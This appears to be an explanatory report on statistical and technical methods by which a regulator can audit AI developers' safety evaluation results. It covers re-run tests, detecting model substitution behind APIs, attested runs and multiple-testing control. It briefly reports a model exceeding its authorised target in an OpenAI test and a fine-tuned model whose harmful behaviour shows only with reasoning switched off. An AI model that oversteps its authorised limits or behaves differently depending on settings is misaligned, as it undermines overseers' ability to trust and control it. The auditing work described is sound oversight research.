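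### Results that vary too little

The best-known check for improbable results concerns Gregor Mendel, the monk who discovered the basic laws of inheritance by breeding peas. In one experiment, he expected three quarters of 7,324 seeds, or 5,493, to be round, and he counted 5,474. The difference of 19 is an unremarkable half a standard deviation or so. But the statistician Fisher argued in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936) that the results as a whole were too close to what Mendel expected.

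Fisher used the chi-square statistic, which for an experiment with two outcomes is the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the variance. It averages 1 if only chance is at work. Fisher added up the statistics for all the experiments. Chance alone would give a total of about 84, but the total in his table, which Pires and Branco (2010) reproduce in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, is only 41.6. Results this close to expectation, or closer, would occur by chance about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco simulated the experiments a million times and obtained a probability of about 2 in 100,000.

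Such a small p-value did not establish what had happened, and at least 50 papers on the dispute appeared between 1964 and 2007. Fisher suggested that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected might have deceived him. As a student in 1911, Fisher had proposed a more innocent explanation, that Mendel unconsciously put doubtful plants in the category that favoured his theory. Pires and Branco also think that unconscious bias can account for the data. An AI developer's staff could make the same mistake if they graded borderline answers while knowing which result the company wanted.

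A regulator might apply Fisher's idea to a developer who reports several runs. In this made-up example, a developer runs the same 500 prompts ten times and reports these numbers of harmful answers: 24, 25, 25, 26, 25, 24, 26, 25, 25, 25. The average is 25, or 5%. The binomial variance is 500 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 23.75, so the counts should typically differ from 25 by about 5, but none differs by more than 1. The squared differences add up to 4, and dividing by 23.75 gives a chi-square statistic of 0.17, where about 9 would be normal. If the binomial model is right and the total is 250, the probability of ten counts this close together is about 6 in 10 million.

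But the binomial model may be badly wrong here. Suppose that 24 of the prompts always produce a harmful answer, two produce one half the time, and the rest never do. The average is again 25, but the variance is only 0.5. A run gives 25 harmful answers half the time, 24 a quarter of the time, and 26 a quarter of the time. In ten runs, the regulator should expect about five counts of 25 and two or three each of 24 and 26. The developer reported six, two and two, which is close to what the regulator should expect.

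The binomial formula suited Mendel's experiments because each seed was a new random draw with a known probability. An AI developer who repeats a test suite gives the model the same prompts every time, and the model may answer nearly all of them the same way, so the formula overestimates the variance between runs. This overestimate protects honest developers when a regulator compares a report with a re-run, but it makes honest results look suspicious in a check for repeated runs that are too similar. Since the true variance could be close to zero, similar counts alone can't show that a developer was dishonest.

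Item-level records can resolve this, because they show how many prompts change outcome between two runs. Half that number estimates the variance. If about one prompt changes each time, the hypothetical counts are unsurprising. If about 40 change but the total stays between 24 and 26, the variance should be about 20, and the probability of counts this similar falls to roughly one in a million. The regulator would then have good reason to ask how the developer obtained the counts. The test also works if the developer drew new prompts at random for every run, because the binomial variance is then correct.

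Fisher also found a different kind of improbable result in the individual plants that Mendel listed as illustrations. Mendel described them as the first ten from each of two experiments, but they had far more seeds than the rest, averaging 44 against 29 in one experiment and 48 against 31 in the other. A plant breeder told Fisher that people picking plants from a bundle unconsciously take the best ones first.

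Regulators can use this idea when a developer provides a supposedly random sample of outputs. Suppose the developer reports 25 harmful answers on 500 prompts and supplies 100 of the outputs, none of them harmful. A random sample would contain no harmful answers only about 0.3% of the time. Unlike the test of repeated counts, this calculation requires no assumption about how much the model's answers vary, because only the choice of sample is random.

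### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Models that do well on one test often do well on similar ones. A regulator could use the scores of earlier models to predict a new model's score on a safety test, and treat a reported score far from the prediction as improbable.

OpenAI's results for Astra show how unreliable it could be to predict one benchmark score from another. Astra had the highest FrontierMath score of the five models in the table, but the lowest of the four with a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but 39% on a version with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. OpenAI built the newer version because models might have already seen the older vulnerabilities. A regulator who predicted one of these two scores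 from the other could have been wrong by 61 points, even if OpenAI reported both accurately.

Safety scores are probably even harder to predict, because developers train models specifically to change them. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48.2% of the time when run without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Such a change could come from successful training, a flaw in the test or a false report, and a reader can't tell which from the other scores.

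The regulator also could not fix the probability of flagging an honest developer, because the null hypothesis implies nothing about how one benchmark relates to another, and an unusual model can have unusual scores even when they are reported honestly. The regulator could estimate the normal size of prediction errors from older models, but there are few of them, and a new leading model may score outside their range. A dishonest developer could make the same prediction and choose a false figure close to it.

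A score far from its predicted value is still a good reason to re-run that test first, but the regulator should base any flag on the result of the re-run.

### What the report must contain

Each check depends on information that developers often omit. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. Comparisons between organisations are also rarely possible, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

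OpenAI's table of alignment results for Astra gives percentages without the number of items. The regulator can sometimes work out a minimum number from a percentage. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.29% on a test of whether it circumvents restrictions, which requires at least 339 attempts if the score is a simple share of attempts. But a minimum isn't enough for the GRIM test, which needs the actual number.

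| Check | What it can find | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Possible percentages (GRIM) | Contradiction | Number of items scored, exclusions, number of runs averaged, rounding rule |
| Several scores from the same data | Contradiction | Number of items of each kind, definition of each score, method of averaging |
| Totals against categories | Contradiction | Items and failures in each category, overlaps, weights, whether all figures come from the same run |
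| One table against another | Contradiction, if the procedure is the same | Model and suite versions, harness, effort setting, date of the run and of any regrading |
| Too little variation | Improbability | Count for every run, whether the prompts were the same, item-level results for at least two runs |
| Sample against total | Improbability | Number of outputs sampled and how the developer chose them |

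Raw counts would be the most useful addition to the report. For example, writing "15 of 480, with 20 crashed prompts excluded" next to 3.1% resolves the apparent contradiction before the regulator has to ask about it.

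## Non-reproducibility in a regulator's re-run

A report can be free of contradictions and still be wrong, so the regulator may also want to re-run the test. A reported result is non-reproducible if the regulator follows the stated procedure and gets a result that differs by more than chance and the agreed tolerance allow. A difference caused by changing the procedure, such as the one between results from ARC Prize's two harnesses, does not make a result non-reproducible.

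Sometimes the stated procedure is ambiguous because the developer's description doesn't match its code. Berriche and colleagues repeatedly found this problem in their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. For each benchmark, they recorded the documented procedure, what the code did, and which version they followed. A regulator should keep the same record, since whether it flags a result may depend on which version it follows.

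### Recomputing, re-running and testing on new prompts

The regulator can choose how much of the developer's work to repeat. It can recompute the reported percentage from saved outputs, run the same prompts through the model again, or write new prompts of the same kind.

Recomputing requires no new answers from the model. If the grader is a program that always grades the same answer the same way, the regulator should get exactly the developer's count. A difference of even one answer then means that someone made a mistake or left out part of the procedure, and the regulator doesn't need a p-value. If the grader is an AI model, the regulator has to allow for possible variation in its verdicts. Recomputing takes little enough work to do first, but it can't show whether the outputs are genuine.

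Rerunning the same prompts is the most direct test of the developer's figure. New prompts can show whether the model behaves worse on unfamiliar requests, but the test must then also account for variation from the choice of prompts.

### Testing the totals

In the invented case, the developer reports 15 harmful answers on 500 prompts and the regulator finds 29. If the regulator has only these totals, it can use the standard test for two proportions. The null hypothesis is that both counts come from the same failure rate, and the best estimate of that rate is 44/1,000, or 4.4%. The gap between the two results is 2.8 percentage points. Its standard error, the standard deviation it would have by chance, is:

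√(0.044 × 0.956 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.0130, or 1.30 percentage points

Dividing 2.8 by 1.30 gives z = 2.16. (The earlier figure of 2.6 standard deviations for the same gap assumed a failure rate of 3%, which implies less variation than 4.4%.) Chance would produce a z of at least 2.16 about 1.5% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.015. This p-value is one-sided, so it counts only gaps in which the re-run looks worse than the report. A regulator that also wanted to flag overstated harm would have to double it.

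This calculation uses the binomial variance, which usually makes the p-value too large when the developer and the regulator run the same 500 prompts. The regulator would flag this report at a threshold of 5% but not at 0.5%, a stricter threshold it might need if it makes many checks.

### Comparing the runs prompt by prompt

With item-level records from both runs, the regulator can see what happened to each prompt. Suppose the 500 prompts divide as follows:

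| | Harmful in the re-run | Safe in the re-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in the developer's run | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Safe in the developer's run | 19 | 466 | 485 |
| Total | 29 | 471 | 500 |

Only the 24 prompts whose outcomes changed can provide evidence that one run was worse than the other; the remaining 476 had the same outcome both times. Under the null hypothesis that each prompt has the same probability of a harmful answer in both runs, a prompt that changes is equally likely to change in either direction, even if some prompts are much more likely than others to produce harmful answers. The 24 changes are then like 24 tosses of a fair coin, of which 19 came up heads.

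The exact McNemar test calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided in the same direction. Of the 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences of 24 tosses, 55,455 have five tails or fewer, so the p-value is 0.0033. This is below 0.5%, although the totals are the same as before.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue against the exact version because it is too cautious. They calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, and at a nominal 5% level it averaged only 2%. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result and would give 0.0020 here. The mid-p test never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it never will. A regulator that has promised a maximum false-alarm rate therefore has good reason to accept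 the exact test's lower power.

### Near-duplicate prompts

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the 24 changes are independent. Suppose the 500 prompts are 100 requests, each in five wordings. If the runs differed only in the model's random choice of words, the calculation would still hold, because every answer would be a new random draw. But a shared cause can change the outcome for all five wordings at once. For example, an AI grader might grade answers to one type of request more strictly on the day of the re-run.

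In the worst case, the 19 new harmful answers come from four requests, and the 5 that disappeared come from one. The regulator then has five independent observations instead of 24. If each request were equally likely to change in either direction, a split of at least 4 to 1 in the same direction would have a probability of 6/32, or 0.19, so there is hardly any evidence left.

The remedy is to treat each group of related prompts as a single unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this when measuring how models' behaviour changes after further training. Two of its tests each have 180 prompts, made up of six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, so it bases its statistics on the 30 questions.

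Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for groups of any size. If dᵢ is the difference between the two runs on prompt i, and d̄ is the average difference over all n prompts, the standard error of d̄ is:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of [Σ within the group of (dᵢ − d̄)]² )

When the differences within a group have the same sign, they add up before squaring and make the standard error larger. Miller measured this effect for single scores on real tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error that allowed for groups was three times the simple one. Regulators can use free libraries such as *evalci* (2026) for paired and grouped comparisons.

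### Adding a tolerance

The McNemar test does not allow for even a small systematic difference between the developer's machines and the API. If the regulator has set a tolerance from pilot runs, it should test the weaker null hypothesis that the true failure rate in the re-run exceeds the developer's by no more than the tolerance.

The regulator subtracts the tolerance from the observed gap and divides the result by the standard error. For separate prompts, the 14-answer gap has a standard error of √(24 − 14²/500), or 4.86 answers. A tolerance of two percentage points is 10 answers, so z = (14 − 10)/4.86 = 0.82 and the p-value is about 0.21. With the one-point tolerance from the earlier pilot example, z is 1.85 and the p-value is 0.032.

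The same records therefore give strong evidence that the two runs differ, but little evidence that they differ by more than two points. At a 5% threshold, the regulator would flag the report if the tolerance were one point, but not if it were two.

### When the regulator can confirm a result

The observed gap is larger than the tolerance, but with a p-value of 0.21, the regulator can't rule out chance as the reason. This doesn't show that the true difference is within the tolerance. A report may go unflagged because it is accurate or because the re-run was too small to detect the error.

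To confirm a result, the regulator needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis. The regulator assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and rejects that assumption only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it.

Suppose the re-run had found 20 harmful answers instead of 29, with 5 prompts harmful only in the developer's run and 10 only in the regulator's. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.15, so the regulator would not flag the report. The equivalence test uses a tolerance of two points, or 10 answers. The gap between the runs is 5 answers, which is 5 below that limit. The standard error is 3.87 answers, so z = 1.29 and the p-value is about 0.10. The regulator therefore also can't confirm, at the 5% level, that the developer understated the rate by less than two points.

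An equivalence test shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A small or noisy re-run helps the developer in an ordinary test for a difference, because it rarely gives a p-value small enough to count against the reported result. In an equivalence test, noise makes the result harder to confirm, so the developer has a reason to provide item-level records, more runs and a more stable suite.

The 5% level now limits the probability of confirming a report that is wrong by the full tolerance, and it doesn't protect honest developers from false alarms. With as much noise as in this example, the regulator would fail to confirm an accurate report about one time in six, so it shouldn't treat a failed confirmation as a flag. It would do better to use three outcomes (flagged, confirmed and inconclusive) and collect more data in inconclusive cases.

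Kaplan's method includes equivalence tests with limits he sets in advance. He also checks the method by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. When he detects no change in a model, he states how large a change could have gone undetected. A regulator could do the same for every report it doesn't flag.

### How many prompts the re-run needs

Before the re-run, the regulator should calculate how likely it is to detect an error that matters. If it compares only totals, the number of prompts it needs on each side is approximately:

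n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the reported rate, p₂ is the true rate and p̄ is their average. The value of z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided threshold of 5% and 2.576 for 0.5%, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power.

If the developer reports 3% and the true rate is 6%, the developer's test and the regulator's re-run each need about 590 prompts at the 5% level and about 1,110 at 0.5%. The 500 prompts in the example give a power of about 74% at the 5% level and 39% at 0.5%. Smaller errors are much harder to detect, and if the true rate is 4%, each test needs almost 4,200 prompts even at the 5% level.

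Item-level records can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. If 4.8% of prompts change outcome between runs, as in the table above, about 330 prompts are enough to detect the difference between 3% and 6% at the 5% significance level, and about 620 at the 0.5% level. The reduction depends on how repeatable the model's answers are, so the regulator should run a pilot to estimate the percentage of prompts that change outcome.

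When a suite is small, the regulator can also run each prompt several times. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models, A and B, that covers this case. With a two-sided threshold, the smallest difference that the test can detect with the chosen power is:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n)

The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the average random variation in a single answer from each model, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten per model lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More runs can't reduce ω², so the improvement levels off. A regulator can leave ω² out if it is drawing conclusions only about the developer's own prompts.

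Tests of long, complicated tasks may have very few attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that one checkpoint (saved version) of a model completed a task in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.18 for this difference. The second checkpoint may well be better, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. If a developer reported 3 completions in 10 attempts, a regulator making ten attempts of its own would need at least 8 completions for the p-value to fall below 5%.

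### A fixed five per cent rule

Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of more than 70 evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute helped to create, uses a simpler rule. Contributors run leading models on part of each new evaluation, often a random 10–20% of the items to save money, and check that the scores are within 5% of the reference results (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). They investigate larger differences, which are fairly common because authors often don't publish details such as the temperature setting.

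The rule uses the same tolerance however many questions are run. Suppose a model's true score is 70% and the tolerance means five percentage points. The score on a random subset of 100 questions will differ from the true score by more than that about 23% of the time, but with 1,000 questions this will happen only about once in 2,000 times. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how many questions the contributor could run.

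The rule would also work badly for rare failures. The regulator's 5.8% is within five percentage points of the developer's 3.0%, so the invented report would pass even though the re-run found nearly twice as many harmful answers. If the rule instead meant 5% of the reported figure, only a count of exactly 15 would pass. Based on the earlier estimate of noise between honest runs, an honest re-run would produce that count about one time in seven.

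These problems matter less for Abbas and colleagues' purpose, which is to find programming errors when someone copies an evaluation into the collection. They recommend proper statistical tests for comparing models. A regulator that might penalise a developer needs a rule with a known false-alarm rate.

### Whether the API serves the reported model

A re-run is evidence about the report only if the API serves the model that the developer tested. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, propose a way to check this from the answers alone. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. It then compares the answers in pairs, scoring each pair by the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is:

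average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the API answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both sources are the same model with the same settings, the result should be close to zero. To get a p-value, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

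Gao and colleagues detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77% at the 5% significance level, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. They detected nearly all cases in which a different model had been substituted, although power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and flagged 11. They could have expected only one or two flags if all 31 had matched Meta's published models.

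A flag from this test doesn't necessarily mean that anyone swapped the model. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of answers have exactly the same distribution, so a harmless difference in settings can also cause a flag. Later methods try to separate such differences from real substitutions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged 78% of replacements by another model and only 8% of small temperature changes, but also 60% of cases in which the same model ran at a temperature of zero. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, reports detecting all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a true rate of up to 17% would be consistent with that result.

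*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, includes the harmless differences in the null hypothesis. The method scores each answer by how surprising its words are under the claimed model. Changes in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the average score is closest to zero, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The threshold for this count is the highest required by any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations in trial runs of the real model.

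In the company's own tests on 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%, slightly above the 5% the threshold was meant to ensure. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model, 200 requests gave a median power of 99% across 16 settings. But the power was zero in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to the same broad null hypothesis, had no power against 10% substitution in the short-answer trials. Accepting more legitimate configurations makes false alarms rarer but can hide real substitutions.

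Most of this research concerns resellers that save money by serving a cheaper model. A regulator checking a developer's own closed model has no public copy to compare it with, but it could use answers recorded during a supervised run as the reference for Gao and colleagues' test. API-TAIL and the earlier method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) both require the model weights, which the Commission can ask for in the EU. If the developer cooperates, the two sides can also agree on the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this makes the answers almost fully predictable, which leaves a dishonest provider much less freedom than a test of distributions does.

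Even if the re-run matches the developer's reported results perfectly, the match applies only to the answers the regulator received. A developer that recognised the regulator's account could give it the tested model and give the public a different one, so the regulator should also send prompts from ordinary accounts.

A match between the regulator's re-run and the developer's results also applies only to the settings the regulator used. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice, even with up to three quarters of the advice harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. If the public can switch reasoning off, the regulator should test the model with and without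 it.

### Attested runs and cryptographic proofs

A regulator could ask for technical proof of which model ran instead of inferring the model's identity from its answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a shielded area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The developer loads its encrypted model there, and the auditor loads the encrypted prompts and test code. After the test, the hardware signs a statement that links the result to hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model, the prompts and the code. Neither side sees the other's secrets, and anyone can check the signature in a public log.

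Running a small Llama model on the prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor, and was about 110 times slower. The paper reports a cost increase of only 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost of using ordinary processors without the shielded area. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times with graphics processors that support the technology, but they have not built that version.

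Memory limits also required compressing the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9%. An attested run of a compressed model might therefore fail to reproduce results that were accurately reported for the uncompressed one.

The regulator still has to trust the hardware maker unless the developer uses cryptographic proofs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the developer publishes a hash of its weights and then proves that each output came from a model with that hash. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, and checking it takes seconds.

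Producing the proof is slow. One proof took 2,781 seconds for a language model with 250,000 parameters, which is thousands of times smaller than the Llama model in the attested runs. Each token of an answer needs its own proof, so at that speed a single machine would take about 13 years to prove 500 answers of 300 tokens each. The work can run in parallel, and newer systems may be faster, but South and colleagues did not consider their system practical for the most advanced models.

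Attestation and cryptographic proof can each rule out made-up results and model swaps during the test. They don't show that the prompts were suitable, that the developer tried hard enough to draw out dangerous behaviour, or that it reported every run. Someone also has to check that the public gets the same model. Both methods let the developer prove which model produced a later answer, though this adds overhead.

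Chance variation also remains. In Schnabl and colleagues' trials, the same compressed model gave toxic answers at rates of 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% on three hardware configurations, which they attribute to random sampling. If the results of an attested run differ from the developer's earlier report, the regulator still needs the statistical tests described above.

### Gaps between developers and outsiders

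Published results show many differences between developers' and outsiders' scores, but they rarely include enough detail to test those differences properly. Like the Inspect Evals rule, the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues used to count differences ignores the number of items, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their collection includes 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider published results. The developers stated none of the basic settings needed to repeat their results, and the outsiders stated about 17% of them on average.

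*The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports by developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and finds that only eight include any third-party evaluation. The developers took at least some of the scores for competing models from other reports in 22 of the 40, and re-ran all the models they compared under one procedure in only eight. When scores come from different reports, a gap between two models may reflect a difference in test procedures.

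A regulator's results can also differ from the developer's because the developer has updated the model without changing its name. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using an API model name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

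## The overall false-alarm rate

A system card may report dozens of results, and each one the regulator checks by re-running the test is another chance to flag an honest developer. If ten checks are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm probability, an honest report has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of passing all of them and about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once.

Regulators in older fields know this problem well. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), calculates that a trial testing ten independent outcomes at 2.5% each has a 22% chance of finding a benefit that does not exist. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which deals with waste sites that test many wells for many chemicals, calculates that running 100 tests at 1% each will wrongly indicate a leak at a clean site more than 63% of the time.

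### What the rate guarantees and who bears the errors

Suppose the regulator checks m results in a report, without knowing which of them are accurate. A procedure has an overall false-alarm rate of at most α if the probability of flagging one or more accurate results is at most α, whichever results are accurate. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives essentially this definition. Statisticians now call this property strong control of the familywise error rate.

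A weaker guarantee would cover only reports that are accurate throughout. A developer with one wrong figure could then lose its protection on the other nine, and the regulator might spend months investigating figures that were right.

False alarms mostly harm honest developers, who lose staff time and reputation and have their releases delayed. When the regulator misses a wrong report, the harm falls mainly on people exposed to a model that is more dangerous than they were told. Limiting the overall false-alarm rate protects only developers, so protecting the public also requires statistical power, the probability of detecting a report that is wrong.

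### Four probabilities that are easy to confuse

The per-check rate is the probability that a single check raises a false alarm, and the overall rate is the probability that at least one check in the whole set does. The false discovery rate is the average share of flags that fall on accurate results, with the share counted as zero when there are no flags.

If a report is accurate throughout, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the overall rate. When part of the report is wrong, the two rates differ, and methods that control only the false discovery rate catch more errors but also raise more false flags. That may suit a regulator deciding which results to examine first, but it is less suitable if each flag has legal consequences.

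The probability that a flagged developer is honest differs from the overall false-alarm rate because it also depends on how common wrong reports are, as in the earlier example of 210 reports. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 reports are wrong, and that the full set of checks flags 80% of wrong reports and 5% of honest ones. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) On average, the regulator flags 40 wrong reports and 47.5 honest ones, so 54% of the flagged reports (47.5/87.5) are honest.

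If the regulator instead ran ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, without correcting for multiple checks, it would flag about 381 honest reports. It would also flag about 44 wrong ones, if each contained a single wrong result that the relevant check detected 80% of the time. About 90% of the flagged reports would be honest.

With the original 5% overall rate, the share would fall to 20% if one report in five were wrong, and rise to 86% if only one in a hundred were. A regulator that doesn't know how many reports are wrong can promise developers an overall false-alarm rate but not a particular share.

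### The Bonferroni bound

The simplest way to keep that promise is to divide the overall rate by the number of checks. Let A₁ and A₂ be the events that the first and second checks flag accurate results. Then:

P(A₁ or A₂) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) − P(A₁ and A₂)

The last term can't be negative, so the probability of at least one false alarm is no greater than the sum of the two separate probabilities. Adding one check at a time gives the same result for any number of checks:

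P(at least one false alarm) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₘ)

The Bonferroni method gives each check a threshold of α/m, so the right-hand side is at most α. With ten checks and an overall rate of at most 5%, the regulator flags only results with p-values of 0.5% or less.

The bound holds whether or not the checks are independent, because dependence changes only how often false alarms coincide, and the bound doesn't depend on that. With ten checks at 0.5%, the overall rate is 4.9% if the checks are independent, 0.5% if their false alarms always occur together, and 5% if they never do. Knowing that the checks were independent would let the regulator raise each threshold only from 0.50% to 0.51%.

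The stricter threshold reduces power. In the earlier example, where the reported rate was 3% and the true rate was 6%, a comparison of totals on 500 prompts had 74% power to detect the difference at the 5% threshold, but only 39% at the 0.5% threshold. The choice of test also matters more. With ten checks, the prompt-by-prompt comparison would still flag the invented developer, but the comparison of totals would not.

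The regulator needs this correction because a single failed check is enough for a flag. If it flagged a report only when every check failed, it could run each one at 5%, since they can't all fail together more often than any one of them fails. But it would miss more wrong reports. Two independent checks with 80% power both detect an error only 64% of the time. For rules in between, *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* considers procedures that limit the probability of k or more false alarms, for which each threshold can be kα/m. A regulator that acted only when at least two of ten checks failed could run each at 1% instead of 0.5%.

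### Holm's procedure

Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni when several results are wrong. The regulator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m. If it is at or below that threshold, the regulator flags that result and compares the next p-value with α/(m − 1), then the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. The regulator stops at the first p-value above its threshold and flags nothing further.

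Here is an example with five checks and an overall rate of 5%:

| Reported result | p-value | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.0033 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Flag |
| Cyberattacks | 0.0120 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Flag |
| Deception | 0.0210 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Stop, no flag |
| Fraud | 0.0300 | Not compared | No flag |
| Persuasion | 0.4000 | Not compared | No flag |

Bonferroni would use 0.0100 for every result and flag only the first.

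Holm's proof shows why the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below α even with the looser thresholds. Suppose m₀ of the results are accurate. By the Bonferroni bound, all their p-values are above α/m₀ with probability at least 1 − α. In that case, when the procedure reaches its first accurate result, the regulator has flagged only wrong results, so at least m₀ results remain and the threshold is at most α/m₀. The accurate result's p-value is above that threshold, so the procedure stops before flagging it.

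Holm gives an example of ten independent tests in which four null hypotheses are true, four are false by a wide margin and two are moderately false. The Bonferroni procedure rejects both of the moderately false hypotheses 43.9% of the time, and Holm's procedure rejects both 56.5% of the time.

Holm's procedure does not help a regulator who is deciding only whether to flag the report as a whole, because the smallest p-value is compared with the same threshold as in the Bonferroni method. It can help the regulator identify more of the results that failed, but this benefit may be small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, in simulated AI evaluations with binary scores, power was 21.0% with Bonferroni and 21.9% with Holm, and the familywise error rate was 2.3% with both.

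AI researchers already use Holm's procedure for related problems. For example, *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) uses it to decide which substitute datasets are adequate for a stated purpose. All the datasets are tested against the same target records, which can make the tests dependent, but Holm's guarantee holds however strong that dependence is.

### Closed testing

Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing, which can also use a combined test such as Fisher's or Stouffer's. A combined test may show that a report contains a wrong result without showing which one it is, but closed testing can often identify it.

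Suppose the regulator checks results A, B and C. For each combination of them (ABC, AB, AC, BC, A, B and C), it tests at the 5% level the null hypothesis that all the results in that combination are accurate. It flags A only if it rejects the null hypothesis for all four combinations that contain A (ABC, AB, AC and A).

This protects accurate results. Suppose that A and B are accurate and C is wrong. The regulator can flag A or B only after rejecting AB, but AB is a true null hypothesis, so the regulator rejects it at most 5% of the time. The same argument works for any set of accurate results and any valid test of each combination. Hommel (1988) shows that using Bonferroni for every combination leads to Holm's procedure.

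According to *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025), every procedure that controls the overall rate and can't be improved upon is a closed test. The drawback is that a closed test has to examine every combination of checks, and there are 1,023 combinations for 10 checks and more than a million for 20. Holm's shortcut reduces this to at most one comparison per check.

Closed testing sometimes lets a regulator flag a report but not any particular result in it. If three independent checks each have a p-value of 0.06, Fisher's test gives a combined p-value of about 0.01, but none of the three is below 0.05 separately. *A general consonance principle for closure tests based on p-values* (Zehetmayer, Koenig and Posch, 2024) modifies such tests so that an overall rejection always identifies at least one result. If a flag opens an inquiry, it may still be useful without identifying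 a result, since the inquiry can look at all three.

### Dividing the budget

The regulator can divide the overall rate unequally among the checks, because the Bonferroni bound requires only that the individual thresholds add up to no more than 5%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, allocates 0.5% to each of four checks and 1% to each of three others, for a total of 5%.

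A regulator with four re-runs might divide a 5% overall false-alarm rate into 2% for biological weapons, 1.5% for cyberattacks, 1% for fraud and 0.5% for offensive language. If each re-run compares totals on 500 prompts, and the developer reports 3% when the true rate is 6%, the power is 59% for biological weapons and 39% for offensive language. Equal shares would give each re-run a power of 52%. The regulator has to fix the shares before it sees any results, or it could give the largest share to whichever result looked worst.

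Checking for true contradictions uses none of the budget. An accurate report never contains one, so the check adds zero to the sum in the Bonferroni bound. The regulator may still misunderstand the procedure, as it could have with the number of FrontierMath problems. No one can calculate the probability of such a misunderstanding, so the regulator can't reserve any of the budget for it and should ask the developer before flagging the report.

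The EPA does something similar with chemicals that a site's background samples have never contained. It leaves them out of the false-alarm budget and treats two consecutive measurable readings as evidence of a leak. Unlike a check for true contradictions, this rule can produce false alarms, though probably very rarely.

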